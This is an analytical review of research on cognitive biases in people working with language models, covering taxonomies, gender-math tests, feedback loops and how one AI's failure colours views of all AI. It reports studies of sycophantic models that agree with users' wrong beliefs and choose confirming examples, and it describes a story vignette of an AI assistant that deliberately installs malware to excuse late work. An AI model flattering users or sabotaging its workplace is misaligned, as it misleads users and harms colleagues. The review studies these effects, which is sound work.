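|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.0% | 56.5% | +8.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 36.5% | 34.5% | +2.0 points |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 2, 7B | 25.7% | 57.8% | −32.1 points |

Only the smallest model clearly followed the stereotype that men are better at math. The two GPT models rated women slightly higher. The larger Llama model answered no for almost everybody, which Echterhoff and colleagues count as a failure to follow the instructions. We therefore can't tell from its tiny gap whether it was fair.

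GPT-4's two-point gap is probably noise. As one remedy, the researchers asked each model to rewrite the prompt so that it would not bias a reader. GPT-4 removed the gender cues from every prompt, but there was still a two-point gap, this time in favour of men. Since a gap of that size can appear without gender cues, the original gap is poor evidence that gender made a difference.

Other remedies had much larger and stranger effects. Adding the sentence "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias" widened GPT-3.5-turbo's gap from 8.5 to 15.5 points. Showing the smallest Llama model one example of right behaviour and one of wrong behaviour moved its gap from 32 points in favour of men to 51 points in favour of women. A person's prejudice would be unlikely to reverse and grow after reading two examples. These models were evidently very sensitive to wording, and the test measured that sensitivity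 along with any association between gender and math.

None of this is a criticism of the study's stated purpose. Echterhoff and colleagues write that language models "do not possess cognition" and that the models' answers only resemble human bias. They leave the effect on people who use the models to future work. *CogBias* (2026), which sorts the biases of language models into four families, also treats the paper as a study of models and cites it as support for a classification of their biases.

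The two papers differ in their definitions as well as their participants. Zhou and colleagues define group attribution bias as generalising to a whole group from a single individual. Echterhoff and colleagues define it as applying characteristics to an entire group based on one's overall impression of it, and they cite a 1976 paper on how stereotypes form. Their test goes from the group to the individual, since the model is told a student's gender and then judges that student's ability. A test of the error that Zhou and colleagues describe would instead describe one woman who is bad at math and then ask about women in general.

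The new Generalization category covers both directions, so the test fits the category, though not the bias it was supposed to illustrate. But the test doesn't support the claim that people show this bias when they use language models, or that the bias is new. The only remaining evidence about people is the handful of model-related actions that Zhou and colleagues themselves labelled Generalization. The rest of the taxonomy does not depend on this example, since a search of the catalogue would have produced the same entries without it.

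### What happened in later models

The 2024 results also no longer describe language models accurately. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) ran the same student profiles through GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3. In each model, the gap between male and female students was below two percentage points. When they instructed the models to adopt different personalities, such as extraverted or neurotic, the gap never exceeded 2.5 points in either direction.

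The same instructions could greatly change other biases. He and Liu measure anchoring by comparing admission decisions made after an earlier student was admitted with those made after an earlier student was rejected. On this measure, the smaller Llama 3 model went from 0.059 to 0.840 when told to be neurotic. So the small gender gaps do not simply mean that the personality prompts had no effect. He and Liu conclude that group attribution bias had minimal influence, and they left it out of their tests of remedies because there was little to reduce.

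This is decent evidence that one well-known stereotype had mostly disappeared from one kind of answer, but weaker evidence about group attribution in general. The stereotype about women and math is among the first anyone would check a model for, so developers may have dealt with it specifically. The smaller Llama 3 model showed a gap of exactly zero, but a model can also get that result by giving every student the same answer, as the Llama 2 model nearly did.

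*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) came closer to testing the classic error. Its test for attribution error put a news item featuring a particular demographic group before a question and counted how often the model's answer named that group. Chance would give 50% with two genders to choose from and 25% with four racial groups. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the least susceptible of the models tested. This design tests whether a recent case influences a judgment about groups, as the welfare experiment of 1980 did, but the subjects were again models.

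*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, a follow-up by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the 2024 paper, does study effects on people. It examined summaries and fact-checks written by five families of models and found that the models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases. It also showed that such biased content affects human decisions. However, the bias involved is framing, which has been on standard lists of biases for decades.

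### Fewer biases instead of more

Some psychologists think the general catalogue of biases is already much too long. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that researchers have studied many biases separately and so missed what they share. They propose that a number of these biases come from the same combination of a basic belief that most people hold and a tendency to process information in ways that agree with it.

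They suggest six such beliefs:

- My experience is a reasonable reference.
- I make correct assessments of the world.
- I am good.
- My group is a reasonable reference.
- My group is good.
- People's attributes, not the context, shape outcomes.

One example is the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in others but not in oneself. Suppose I believe I make correct assessments. When somebody disagrees with me, I look for flaws in their reasoning and find some. I don't search my own reasoning as hard, so I conclude that the other person is the biased one. The belief and the uneven search are enough to produce the blind spot without a separate mechanism.

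The voting form of the group attribution error fits the scheme fairly well. Participants who believe that people's attributes shape outcomes will take the result of a vote as a sign of the members' attitudes and pay little attention to the voting rule.

If Oeberst and Imhoff are right, the ten categories should have been reduced rather than expanded to fifteen. Zhou and colleagues used three different labels, Belief Confirmation, Generalization and Comparison, for three programmers who trusted a model less after it failed. A simpler description would be that each programmer formed a low opinion of the model and then acted on it.

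But the theory explains only why a belief the person already has survives new information. The programmer who stopped using models for debugging got no new information about how well they debug, because he or she had stopped asking them. If the programmer made a mistake, it was in generalizing from one failure to all bugs, and a tendency to protect existing beliefs does not explain that step. The readers in the welfare experiment made a similar leap from one recipient to recipients in general.

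Automation bias is even harder to fit into the theory. People who believe that they assess the world correctly should, if anything, be reluctant to take a machine's word over their own. Yet Suggester Preference, the category that contains automation bias, was the second most common category in model-related actions. One could add a seventh belief, perhaps that machines are objective, but adding one for every bias that doesn't fit would soon remove the theory's main attraction, its simplicity.

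Oeberst and Imhoff offer their framework for discussion and apply it to only some biases. A sympathetic account in the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter extends it to all cognitive biases, but describes the paper as giving "only a rough sketch of the theory". In the same year, Dan Simon and Stephen Read proposed a rival explanation. They traced a variety of biases to coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their beliefs and their reading of the evidence until the two fit together. Both proposals make it plausible that the catalogue counts some biases more than once, but their disagreement about the common cause suggests that it is too early to replace the catalogue with either.

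The appeal of a shorter list is partly practical. *‘Belief-Consistent Information Processing’ vs. ‘Coherence-Based Reasoning’* (2024), written for intelligence analysts, recommends Oeberst and Imhoff's paper as compulsory reading because it makes so many biases easier to understand. Busy analysts cannot check every judgment against 200 definitions, and presumably programmers can't either.

### Computers as social actors

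The known-bias view also draws on research into how people treat computers, which began long before language models. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers with the social habits they use on one another, even without believing that computers are human. Participants in such experiments typically denied believing this and said they would never be polite to a machine.

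In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then answered questions about its performance. They rated it higher when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work when talking to that colleague.

Stereotypes carried over as well. In 1997, Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green tested computers that spoke with male or female voices. People rated the female-voiced computer as a better teacher of love and relationships and a worse teacher of technical subjects. This study would have been a better citation for Zhou and colleagues than the one they chose, because it shows people applying a belief about a human group when they judge a computer. It is also almost thirty years old, so it doesn't support calling the bias new.

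The Humanization category describes much the same thing. Seven of the fourteen programmers showed it, and one said that "Copilot just knows what [he] wants to type", although the suggestion on the screen was wrong. In the survey, 57% of the developers thought Humanization had no effect on the work. That is plausible for a polite "thank you", but someone who thinks a tool knows their intentions has a reason to check its output less.

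This older research also casts doubt on the decision by Zhou and colleagues to leave some biases that arise when people collaborate out of the new taxonomy. If people are polite to a desktop computer and apply gender stereotypes to its voice, the biases they show towards colleagues are among the first to look for when they work with a program that converses fluently. The known-bias view therefore does not always lead to a shorter list, and here it suggests that the team should have kept some of the old biases it removed.

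Researchers can use the old experiments to decide which biases to look for, but not to determine how strong these effects are with language models or when treating a model like a person is a mistake. The computers of the 1990s followed simple scripts, and a social response to them was nearly always out of place. A language model does respond to how a request is phrased, so explaining a task to it as one would to a colleague is often sensible.

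### What a field taxonomy is for

One reply is that a field taxonomy does not need to contain a new bias. Psychologists already knew the biases in both of the older software taxonomies, so requiring novelty would rule those out too. The same bias can also require different practical guidance in different fields.

A good regrouping can draw distinctions that matter in one kind of work and hardly matter elsewhere. The student who pasted in CSS that he doubted and the professional who pasted in a dashboard without reading it did much the same thing on the screen. In the older scheme, both could count as Subconscious Action. The new scheme puts the student under Instant Gratification and the professional under Suggester Preference, so it distinguishes haste from misplaced trust. Haste and trust in machines were both already known, but telling them apart is useful to someone who wants to help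 these two people.

This reply preserves the taxonomy but weakens some of the claims made for it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that working with language models "exposes developers to new biases", and they had expected to find some unique to collaboration between people and AI. A useful rearrangement of old biases supports neither statement, but it does support the more modest claim that the lists of biases in software development omitted some, including the group attribution error.

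## The case that some errors belong to the interaction, not to the person

The arguments about a new taxonomy and about old biases in a new setting both place the bias in the programmer. When Zhou and colleagues labelled an action, they described what they took the programmer to be thinking and treated the model's answer only as what prompted it. Some researchers object that the programmer is the wrong unit of analysis. If an error arises only when a certain kind of question gets a certain kind of answer, no list of human biases will predict it.

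von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, calls this position interactionist and compares it to the end of the nature-nurture debate, when psychologists stopped asking whether genes or upbringing determine behaviour and began to study how they act together. On this view, a person's bias shapes the prompt, the model's output shapes the person's next judgment, and that judgment shapes the next prompt. With two colleagues, von Felten introduced the term "compound human-AI bias" for the joint result. It covers cases where the two biases amplify each other and cases where they partly cancel.

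A toy calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that a person's estimates are too high by *b* points, that the model's answers are too high by *g* times as much, and that after each answer the person moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it. The person's new bias is

*b* + *k*(*gb* − *b*) = *b*(1 + *k*(*g* − 1)).

The bias grows when *g* is above 1 and shrinks when *g* is below 1. Take someone who starts 3 points too high and moves a tenth of the way toward the model's answer each round. After ten rounds, this person is about 7.8 points too high if the model doubles the bias, but only about 1 point too high if the model is accurate. The starting bias and the readiness to listen are the same in both cases, so knowing everything about the person would not tell us whether the error will grow or shrink.

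### One exchange, step by step

Von Felten asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, ending the question with "am I right?" The answer mentioned restricted voting rights and rejected election results before giving the other side's view. When asked the same question about the left, ChatGPT listed nothing similar and only asked what the user had in mind. The example shows how someone who wants confirmation could take the opening of the first answer and ignore the rest. One answer to each question does not prove a political slant, and von Felten does not claim that it does.

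An invented example helps show what the person and the model each contribute to an error. A programmer believes a web page is slow because of the database, but the actual cause is that the images are too large. She asks a model, "It's the database, isn't it?"

| Step | What happens | What each party contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | She asks for confirmation of the one cause she has thought of | The person narrows the search, a form of confirmation bias |
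| Answer | The model agrees and explains how databases slow pages down | The model agrees too readily and leaves out other causes |
| Judgment | She becomes almost certain | The person treats the answer as independent evidence, though her own question produced it |
| Next question | She asks how to speed up the database | Her firmer belief now sets the topic for the model |

A change to either her question or the model's reply could have prevented the error. If she had asked why the page was slow, even a very agreeable model would have had no guess to agree with. If the model had replied by asking about the size of the images, her narrow, leading question would have done no harm.

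Models often contribute to these errors by agreeing with a user's beliefs at the expense of truth, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests in which a user stated a wrong belief in a form like "I believe the answer is X". Across seven model families, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some models are therefore about twice as likely as others to agree with the same wrong belief.

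### When the output alone moves a judgment

The interactionist view needs evidence that a model's output changes what people decide. One possible source is a study in which Alessa and colleagues had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and judge whether news items were true or false.

| Problem in the output | How they looked for it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed framing | A classifier labelled source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed | 26.42% |
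| Primacy | The summary resembled the first third of the source more than the middle third, by a set margin | 10.12% |
| Hallucination | The model judged real and negated news items from after its training data ended | 60.33% |

The framing rate may be too high. The classifier was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which matched the customers' star ratings on 92% of the 500 reviews checked. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even when the sentiment had not changed. That is close to the framing rate for reviews in three of the four models the team tested first. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a confusing review tends to have a confusing summary, so the true correction is smaller. The models were also small or old by current standards. The largest open one had 27 billion parameters, and the only closed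 one was GPT-3.5-turbo.

A peer reviewer also pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. People choose what to stress when they summarise, too. In their reply, Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether models were worse than people at this, and argued that what matters for deployment is whether the models' bias is acceptable.

The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had tested whether the altered text affected anyone's decisions, so the team added an experiment. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries written by a model. The researchers had picked cases in which the model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52%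 for readers of the originals, and were willing to pay 4.5% more. The university and the paper's abstract both describe the first result as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

This is good evidence that output can change a decision, but a poor guide to how often that happens. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four models. Only about 4% of review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off.

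It is also doubtful that the readers were biased. Framing bias is a response to different wordings of the same facts. But a summary that turns a complaint into praise changes the facts, and someone who believes it is reasoning sensibly from bad information. The experiment therefore supports one part of the interactionist case, that a decision can go wrong without human bias. But the error belongs to the model rather than to the interaction, because the readers never asked the model anything.

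### Agreeable answers and firmer beliefs

Batista and Griffiths studied a real exchange, and their analysis begins with a user who has no bias. This user updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard in probability theory for learning from evidence. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, but the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's latest guess.

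Suppose the user is trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. She is 70% sure it is "even numbers going up by two" and gives the remaining 30% to "any even numbers". The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. If it picked at random from the sequences that follow the rule, it would show one like this every time under the narrow rule and, say, one time in ten under the broad rule. Assuming this, she moves her odds from 70:30 to 700:30 and becomes 96% sure of the narrow rule. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, she would have seen such a sequence under either rule, and she should have stayed at 70%.

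Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Write *h* for a hypothesis, *d*₀ for what users knew at the start and *d*₁ for an example that the chatbot drew to fit a user's guess. If users make each guess as often as its probability warrants, then

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Across many users, the average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so users as a group get no closer to the truth. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one guess grows more certain of it. With a fair sample, users would converge on the truth if it was among the hypotheses they were considering.

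They tested this on 557 people with a version of Peter Wason's 1960 task. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated their confidence again after each. The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
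| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

The chatbot's default behaviour did about as badly as deliberate confirmation and inflated people's confidence about as much. Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, differences in their biases cannot explain the fivefold gap between the top and bottom rows.

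One result is hard to explain by flattery alone. If agreement were the whole problem, contradiction should have helped a lot, but the difference between the contradicting and confirming chatbots was small enough to be chance. Random examples did much better than either. This fits the mathematical argument that the harm comes from choosing examples according to the user's guess instead of drawing them from the full range the rule allows. The confidence results are a little less secure, because 16% of those who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones.

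In Wason's original task, participants proposed their own sequences and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess, which is why the task became a standard demonstration of confirmation bias. In the new version, the same one-sided search takes place, but the chatbot, not the person, chooses the sequences.

Something similar happens with people's beliefs about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute. In the other, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Those who got agreeable answers rated their own conduct as more right than did those who got less agreeable ones, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45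 and 0.49 points respectively.

We can't check who was right in these quarrels, so we can't tell from the results which group judged more accurately. The less agreeable model may also have caused part of the gap by talking people out of a fair opinion of themselves. But the live experiment is closer to ordinary use than a number game, so its smaller effect is probably the better guide.

Batista and Griffiths also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with an agreeable model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent. This is a response to praise, so it differs from the LLM fallacy, in which people take output they produced with a model as evidence of their own unaided ability. Participants rated the agreeable answers as better, which gives people a reason to return to the model that misleads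 them. Dohnány and colleagues use the same kind of feedback loop to explain how long conversations with chatbots could strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. They argue that the chatbots' limitations alone cannot explain this risk, which also depends on human biases.

### What repetition adds

A feedback loop can also involve many people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people glanced at arrays of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

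Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. This happened because a classifier can score best by always giving the more common answer when the training answers are too noisy for it to tell the arrays apart. They confirmed this with artificial data. When they trained the classifier on labels that were correct apart from a 3-point bias towards "sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. It called every array sad when the labels were random with the same bias.

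Finally, a new group judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer each time and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time, so on average they had no bias to amplify. In the last block of trials, their first answer was "sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave that answer before seeing the classifier's answer for the same array, so they had learned the bias.

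Two further conditions separate the effect of the answers from the effect of people's beliefs about their source. Participants' bias did not grow when they saw other people's judgments, correctly labelled. It grew somewhat when the classifier's answers were labelled as human, and also when human answers were labelled as AI. It grew most when the classifier's answers were correctly labelled. The model therefore contributed a stronger and more consistent signal, and the participants contributed extra trust in a machine. That trust wasn't foolish, since the researchers had told them that the algorithm had been trained for the task, and Glickman and Sharot say that learning from a system one thinks superior can be perfectly rational.

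People who worked with an accurate system, by contrast, made better judgments afterwards. Von Felten reports that unbiased advice from a disease-screening tool helped users tell common diseases from rare ones.

The term "feedback loop" slightly overstates this result, because the experiment covers only one turn of the loop. The classifier learned from one group and influenced another, but the researchers did not retrain it on the second group's answers. The classifier was also simple, and unlike a chatbot's, its answers did not depend on what the participant had just said.

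### Blame among several agents

Programmers increasingly work with several AI agents, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it. When a fault appears days later, they have to work out which agent to stop trusting. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a similar problem using a naval battle game.

Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft with the help of two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other recommended how many to send to attack. In each game, the players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. They each played six games that counted.

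The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they launched defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured launching them immediately and together, so the sensible correction after a poor score was to overrule that adviser. Many players instead left their defence as it was and attacked later, although attack timing affected the score less. They made this change much less often after a good result. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people misattribute responsibility among AI agents when the outcome comes only after a chain of decisions.

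The evidence supports the finding about behaviour better than the conclusion about blame. The players answered questions about their trust in each adviser, but the analysis does not use their answers. A player may attack later without blaming the attack adviser. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players attributed their losses to weak defence and kept aircraft in reserve. If so, the players were right about the problem but chose the wrong remedy.

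The order of the games may also explain some of the changes after a loss. Players did worst in the hard games, and any game that followed a hard one was easier, so they may have been responding to a different opponent. Parakh and Feigh also caution that their "best" strategy is only the one that scored best in these games.

Even if the players did blame the wrong adviser, they would have distinguished between the two systems. That is nearly the opposite of moral spillover, in which one member's act changes the moral judgment of a whole group. The experiment also doesn't show that the error is specific to AI, because no group had human advisers. A general with two human advisers and a late report from the battlefield might make the same mistake.

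### Whether the human step is just an old bias

A defender of the ordinary lists can name the human error in each of these experiments. The programmer with the leading question shows confirmation bias, and the people who adopted a classifier's view of faces show something close to automation bias. Even the unbiased user in Batista and Griffiths' analysis makes a familiar mistake, since she ignores how her examples were selected. The 1980 welfare experiment, titled *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, was about this mistake.

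The last comparison weakens the argument less than it seems to. The readers in 1980 disregarded statistics showing that the case was unusual. Someone who plays a number game with a chatbot has no such warning and could reasonably expect the examples to be informative. This excuse is weaker for someone who has used chatbots for years and knows that they flatter users.

Supporters of the interactionist view have not offered a replacement for the lists either. The first of five steps in von Felten's own plan is to extend an existing chart of human biases with those seen in work with AI, and only the fourth is to study how human and AI biases interact. *CogBias*, the 2026 classification of models' biases, has a family called "Response & Interaction-Induced", which is a useful inventory of what a model brings to an exchange but does not cover the exchange itself. The family consists of habits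 that models acquire in training, such as agreeing, being wordy and sounding positive. Its main test involves no user and measures how often a model picks the first option in a list, which three models did 77% to 79% of the time when chance would give 37%.

Interactionists reply that a name for the human step, even a fair one like "automation bias", is not enough to predict the size or direction of the error. People with no average bias towards "sad" ended up more than 11 points too high after working with one classifier, whereas an accurate system would have improved their judgment.

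This reply is weaker than it seems, because the same is true of biases that have nothing to do with AI. How far an anchor distorts an estimate depends on the anchor, yet psychologists have always described anchoring as a human tendency with particular triggers, not as a property of the person and the number together.

Conversation with a model differs from this in that a chatbot's answer depends on what the person has just said, whereas an experimenter fixes an anchor in advance. The person therefore helps to produce the evidence that misleads them. This is a good reason to study the person and the model together, but only where the output responds to the user. The altered reviews and the sad-faces classifier would have been the same for any reader. In the number game and the live conversations about quarrels, the output did respond to the user, and the case for errors that belong to the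 interaction depends mainly on these studies.

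## Whether people judge all AI systems by one

The study that Zhou and colleagues cited for group attribution bias tested only models, but other researchers have looked for the bias in people. They tell participants about an AI system that does something wrong, or have them work with one that makes mistakes, and then ask them about other AI systems.

Such a test needs a comparison group that reads about an ordinary act instead of a bad one, because some people distrust AI before they read anything. It also needs a version of the story about a human, because people generalise from one person to a whole group too, as the 1980 welfare experiment showed.

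### One dishonest assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, made both comparisons in two experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance. They tested for moral spillover from one assistant to its whole group. Americans recruited online read a short story about an office assistant who does calculations, looks things up and summarises information. About half read about a human assistant and the rest about an AI. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company computers to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts colleagues' work and gets many of them scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloads specialised software by the standard procedure, and nothing much happens.

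Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave immorally in six ways, such as doing something illegal after being ordered not to. They answered the same questions about the assistant's group. Manoli and colleagues call the average rating negative moral agency.

In the first experiment, with 720 people, the groups were chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. The second, with 684 people, differed in three ways: the assistant had a name, Ezal; the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general"; and everyone rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

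| Group rated | After the ordinary act | After the sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, one bad assistant damaged the reputation of both AIs and humans, and the two changes did not differ significantly. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans, and the difference was highly significant. Participants also rated how much moral concern each group deserves. After the sabotage, the rating for AIs fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the rating for humans went from 6.59 to 6.34, which was not a significant change.

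Participants in the second experiment judged Ezal about as harshly whether Ezal was an AI or a human, but they spread the blame to the rest of the group much more when Ezal was an AI. The sabotage raised Ezal's own rating by 2.79 points when Ezal was an AI and by 2.88 when Ezal was human. Opinion of AIs in general moved about 39% as far as opinion of the AI culprit, while opinion of humans in general moved about 3% as far as opinion of the human one.

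The term "double standard" is slightly misleading, because even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 versus 4.15). Their opinion of AIs fell further than their opinion of humans, but it started much higher.

The story is rather strange because it gives a chatbot a human motive, wanting an excuse for late work, and readers may take it as science fiction. Manoli and colleagues excluded 16% of their recruits from the first experiment and 21% from the second, many of them for failing to say whether the assistant was a person or an AI. The remaining participants were presumably more attentive than most people reading the news. The second experiment also changed three things at once, so we can't tell which of them protected the reputation of humans.

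### Why AI systems might seem alike

Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, but they did not measure this. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) measured it in *Algorithmic Transference*, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, mostly about mistakes in government. They use "algorithmic transference" to mean that people generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people.

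The first study used a real news story about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made the calculation, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The other studies varied the story and the participants.

| Failure in the story | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
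|---|---|---|
| Cuts to home care | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong welfare payments, nationally representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of fraud, people in computing and high-tech work | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits, usual error rate given | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| The same failure, new participants | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same failure, with a note that the algorithms (or people) differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

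The effect is moderate and very consistent. It also appeared among people with a technical background, which makes it relevant to programmers. In the fourth study in the table, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored higher generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

Longoni and colleagues explain the effect by social categorisation, the sorting of oneself and others into groups. In their account, people see AI systems as a group they do not belong to and therefore as similar to one another, a bias called outgroup homogeneity. They then treat one system's failure as evidence about the others.

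They have some evidence for each step. When they asked 300 people how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and people doing the same jobs averaged 5.34. In the study with the knowledge test, participants rated the similarity of the algorithms that states use at 5.60 and the similarity of people in those jobs at 4.46. Statistically, this difference in perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point difference in failure ratings.

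That calculation is weaker than it looks, because participants said how similar algorithms are only after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail. Someone who has just predicted a second failure has a reason to call the algorithms alike. The last two rows of the table are better evidence, because the researchers changed the perceived similarity themselves. Some participants read a note saying that states rely on different contractors and that the resulting algorithms share few similarities. With this note, the gap between algorithms and people fell from 0.89 points to 0.19, which is small enough to be due to chance. The note nearly told participants what to answer, but a similar note about people made no difference to the ratings of people, so participants were not just taking any hint to be lenient.

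The effect was larger among people who felt uneasy about new technology, and it disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues read the second result as a sign that human oversight stops people from generalizing the failure to other algorithms. A simpler explanation may be that a supervised algorithm is presumably safer than the unsupervised one that failed, so participants had a reason to expect fewer errors from it even if they thought all algorithms were alike.

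There is also an explanation that does without outgroups. People have met thousands of human beings and only a few AI systems, so one more case should change their opinion of AI more. Suppose that someone's experience of a group amounts to *n* remembered cases, and that a share *m* of these were bad. After one more bad case, the share is

(*nm* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

If *m* is 20%, the opinion of AI held by a person who remembers ten AI systems rises to 27%. If the same person remembers a thousand people, their opinion of humans rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This calculation does not assume that the person believes AI systems are all alike. Manoli and colleagues mention lack of experience as a possible cause of their result. The knowledge test does not rule this out, since it covered technical matters and, as Longoni and colleagues concede, not everyday experience with AI.

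### Where the two papers disagree

Manoli and colleagues say their first experiment is in tension with algorithmic transference, because the human assistants' reputation suffered too. They explain that personal assistants have a narrow occupation and seem much alike, so people can judge the others by one, whereas humanity as a whole is too varied for that. This fits the difference between their two experiments. It does not really explain why Longoni and colleagues got a different result, because the people in those studies also had a narrow occupation, calculating benefits for a state.

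Every participant in the studies in *Algorithmic Transference* read about a failure. Without a comparison group that read about no failure, we cannot tell how much of a rating such as 5.32 comes from the story and how much from what participants already thought of government algorithms.

The results from Manoli and colleagues would have been misleading without the ratings after the ordinary act. If they had compared only the two groups that read about sabotage, chatbots in the first experiment would have come out worse than human assistants by 0.44 points (3.93 against 3.49). That gap is close to the half-point gaps in the first three rows of the table above, and it would have looked like algorithmic transference. In the second experiment, the same comparison would have made humans look worse than AIs by 0.54 points, suggesting that human wrongdoing spreads more.

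The disagreement in the first experiment is also smaller than it seems. The chatbots' rating changed by 0.37 points more than the human assistants' did, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The published test implies a plausible range from roughly zero to three quarters of a point, which would easily include an effect like the one Longoni and colleagues report.

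Some of the remaining difference may come from what went wrong. Planting malicious software is deliberate, so it is stronger evidence of character than miscalculating a benefit, which readers can easily imagine a clerk doing on a bad day. The human versions of the benefit stories were also less believable than the algorithmic ones. In the story about welfare payments, a single "poorly trained" person had pushed people across Britain into poverty, and readers may have thought this too odd to judge other clerks by.

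There is good evidence that one AI's wrongdoing lowers people's opinion of AI in general, since it did so in both experiments with a proper comparison. The evidence that the effect is larger for AI than for people is weaker, because it comes mainly from one experiment, with support from 13 studies that are all missing the same baseline.

### Several machines at once

Researchers in aviation and industry had studied a similar question for decades before these papers appeared. An operator often works with several automated aids, one of which may be faulty. If operators lose trust only in the faulty aid, this is called component-specific trust. If they lose trust in the other aids too, it is called system-wide trust, or the pull-down effect. These experiments have an advantage over stories because most participants use the machines.

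*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments on whether a fault in one automated system lowers trust in others. The results changed over time. In the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed, and they kept their trust in the other two. Later experiments mostly found that trust in the other systems fell too. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes a typical set-up, in which participants watch eight gauges, each with its own automated aid, and the aid for the first gauge is right only 70% of the time. In such tasks, people usually lose some trust in the sound aids, but less than they lose in the faulty one.

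A fault in one automated aid can lower people's trust in the others, and this is hard to prevent. In one study, feedback on how each aid was performing helped operators tell the aids apart but did not fully prevent the loss of trust in the reliable ones. Another study gave people four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and a fault in one still lowered trust in the rest.

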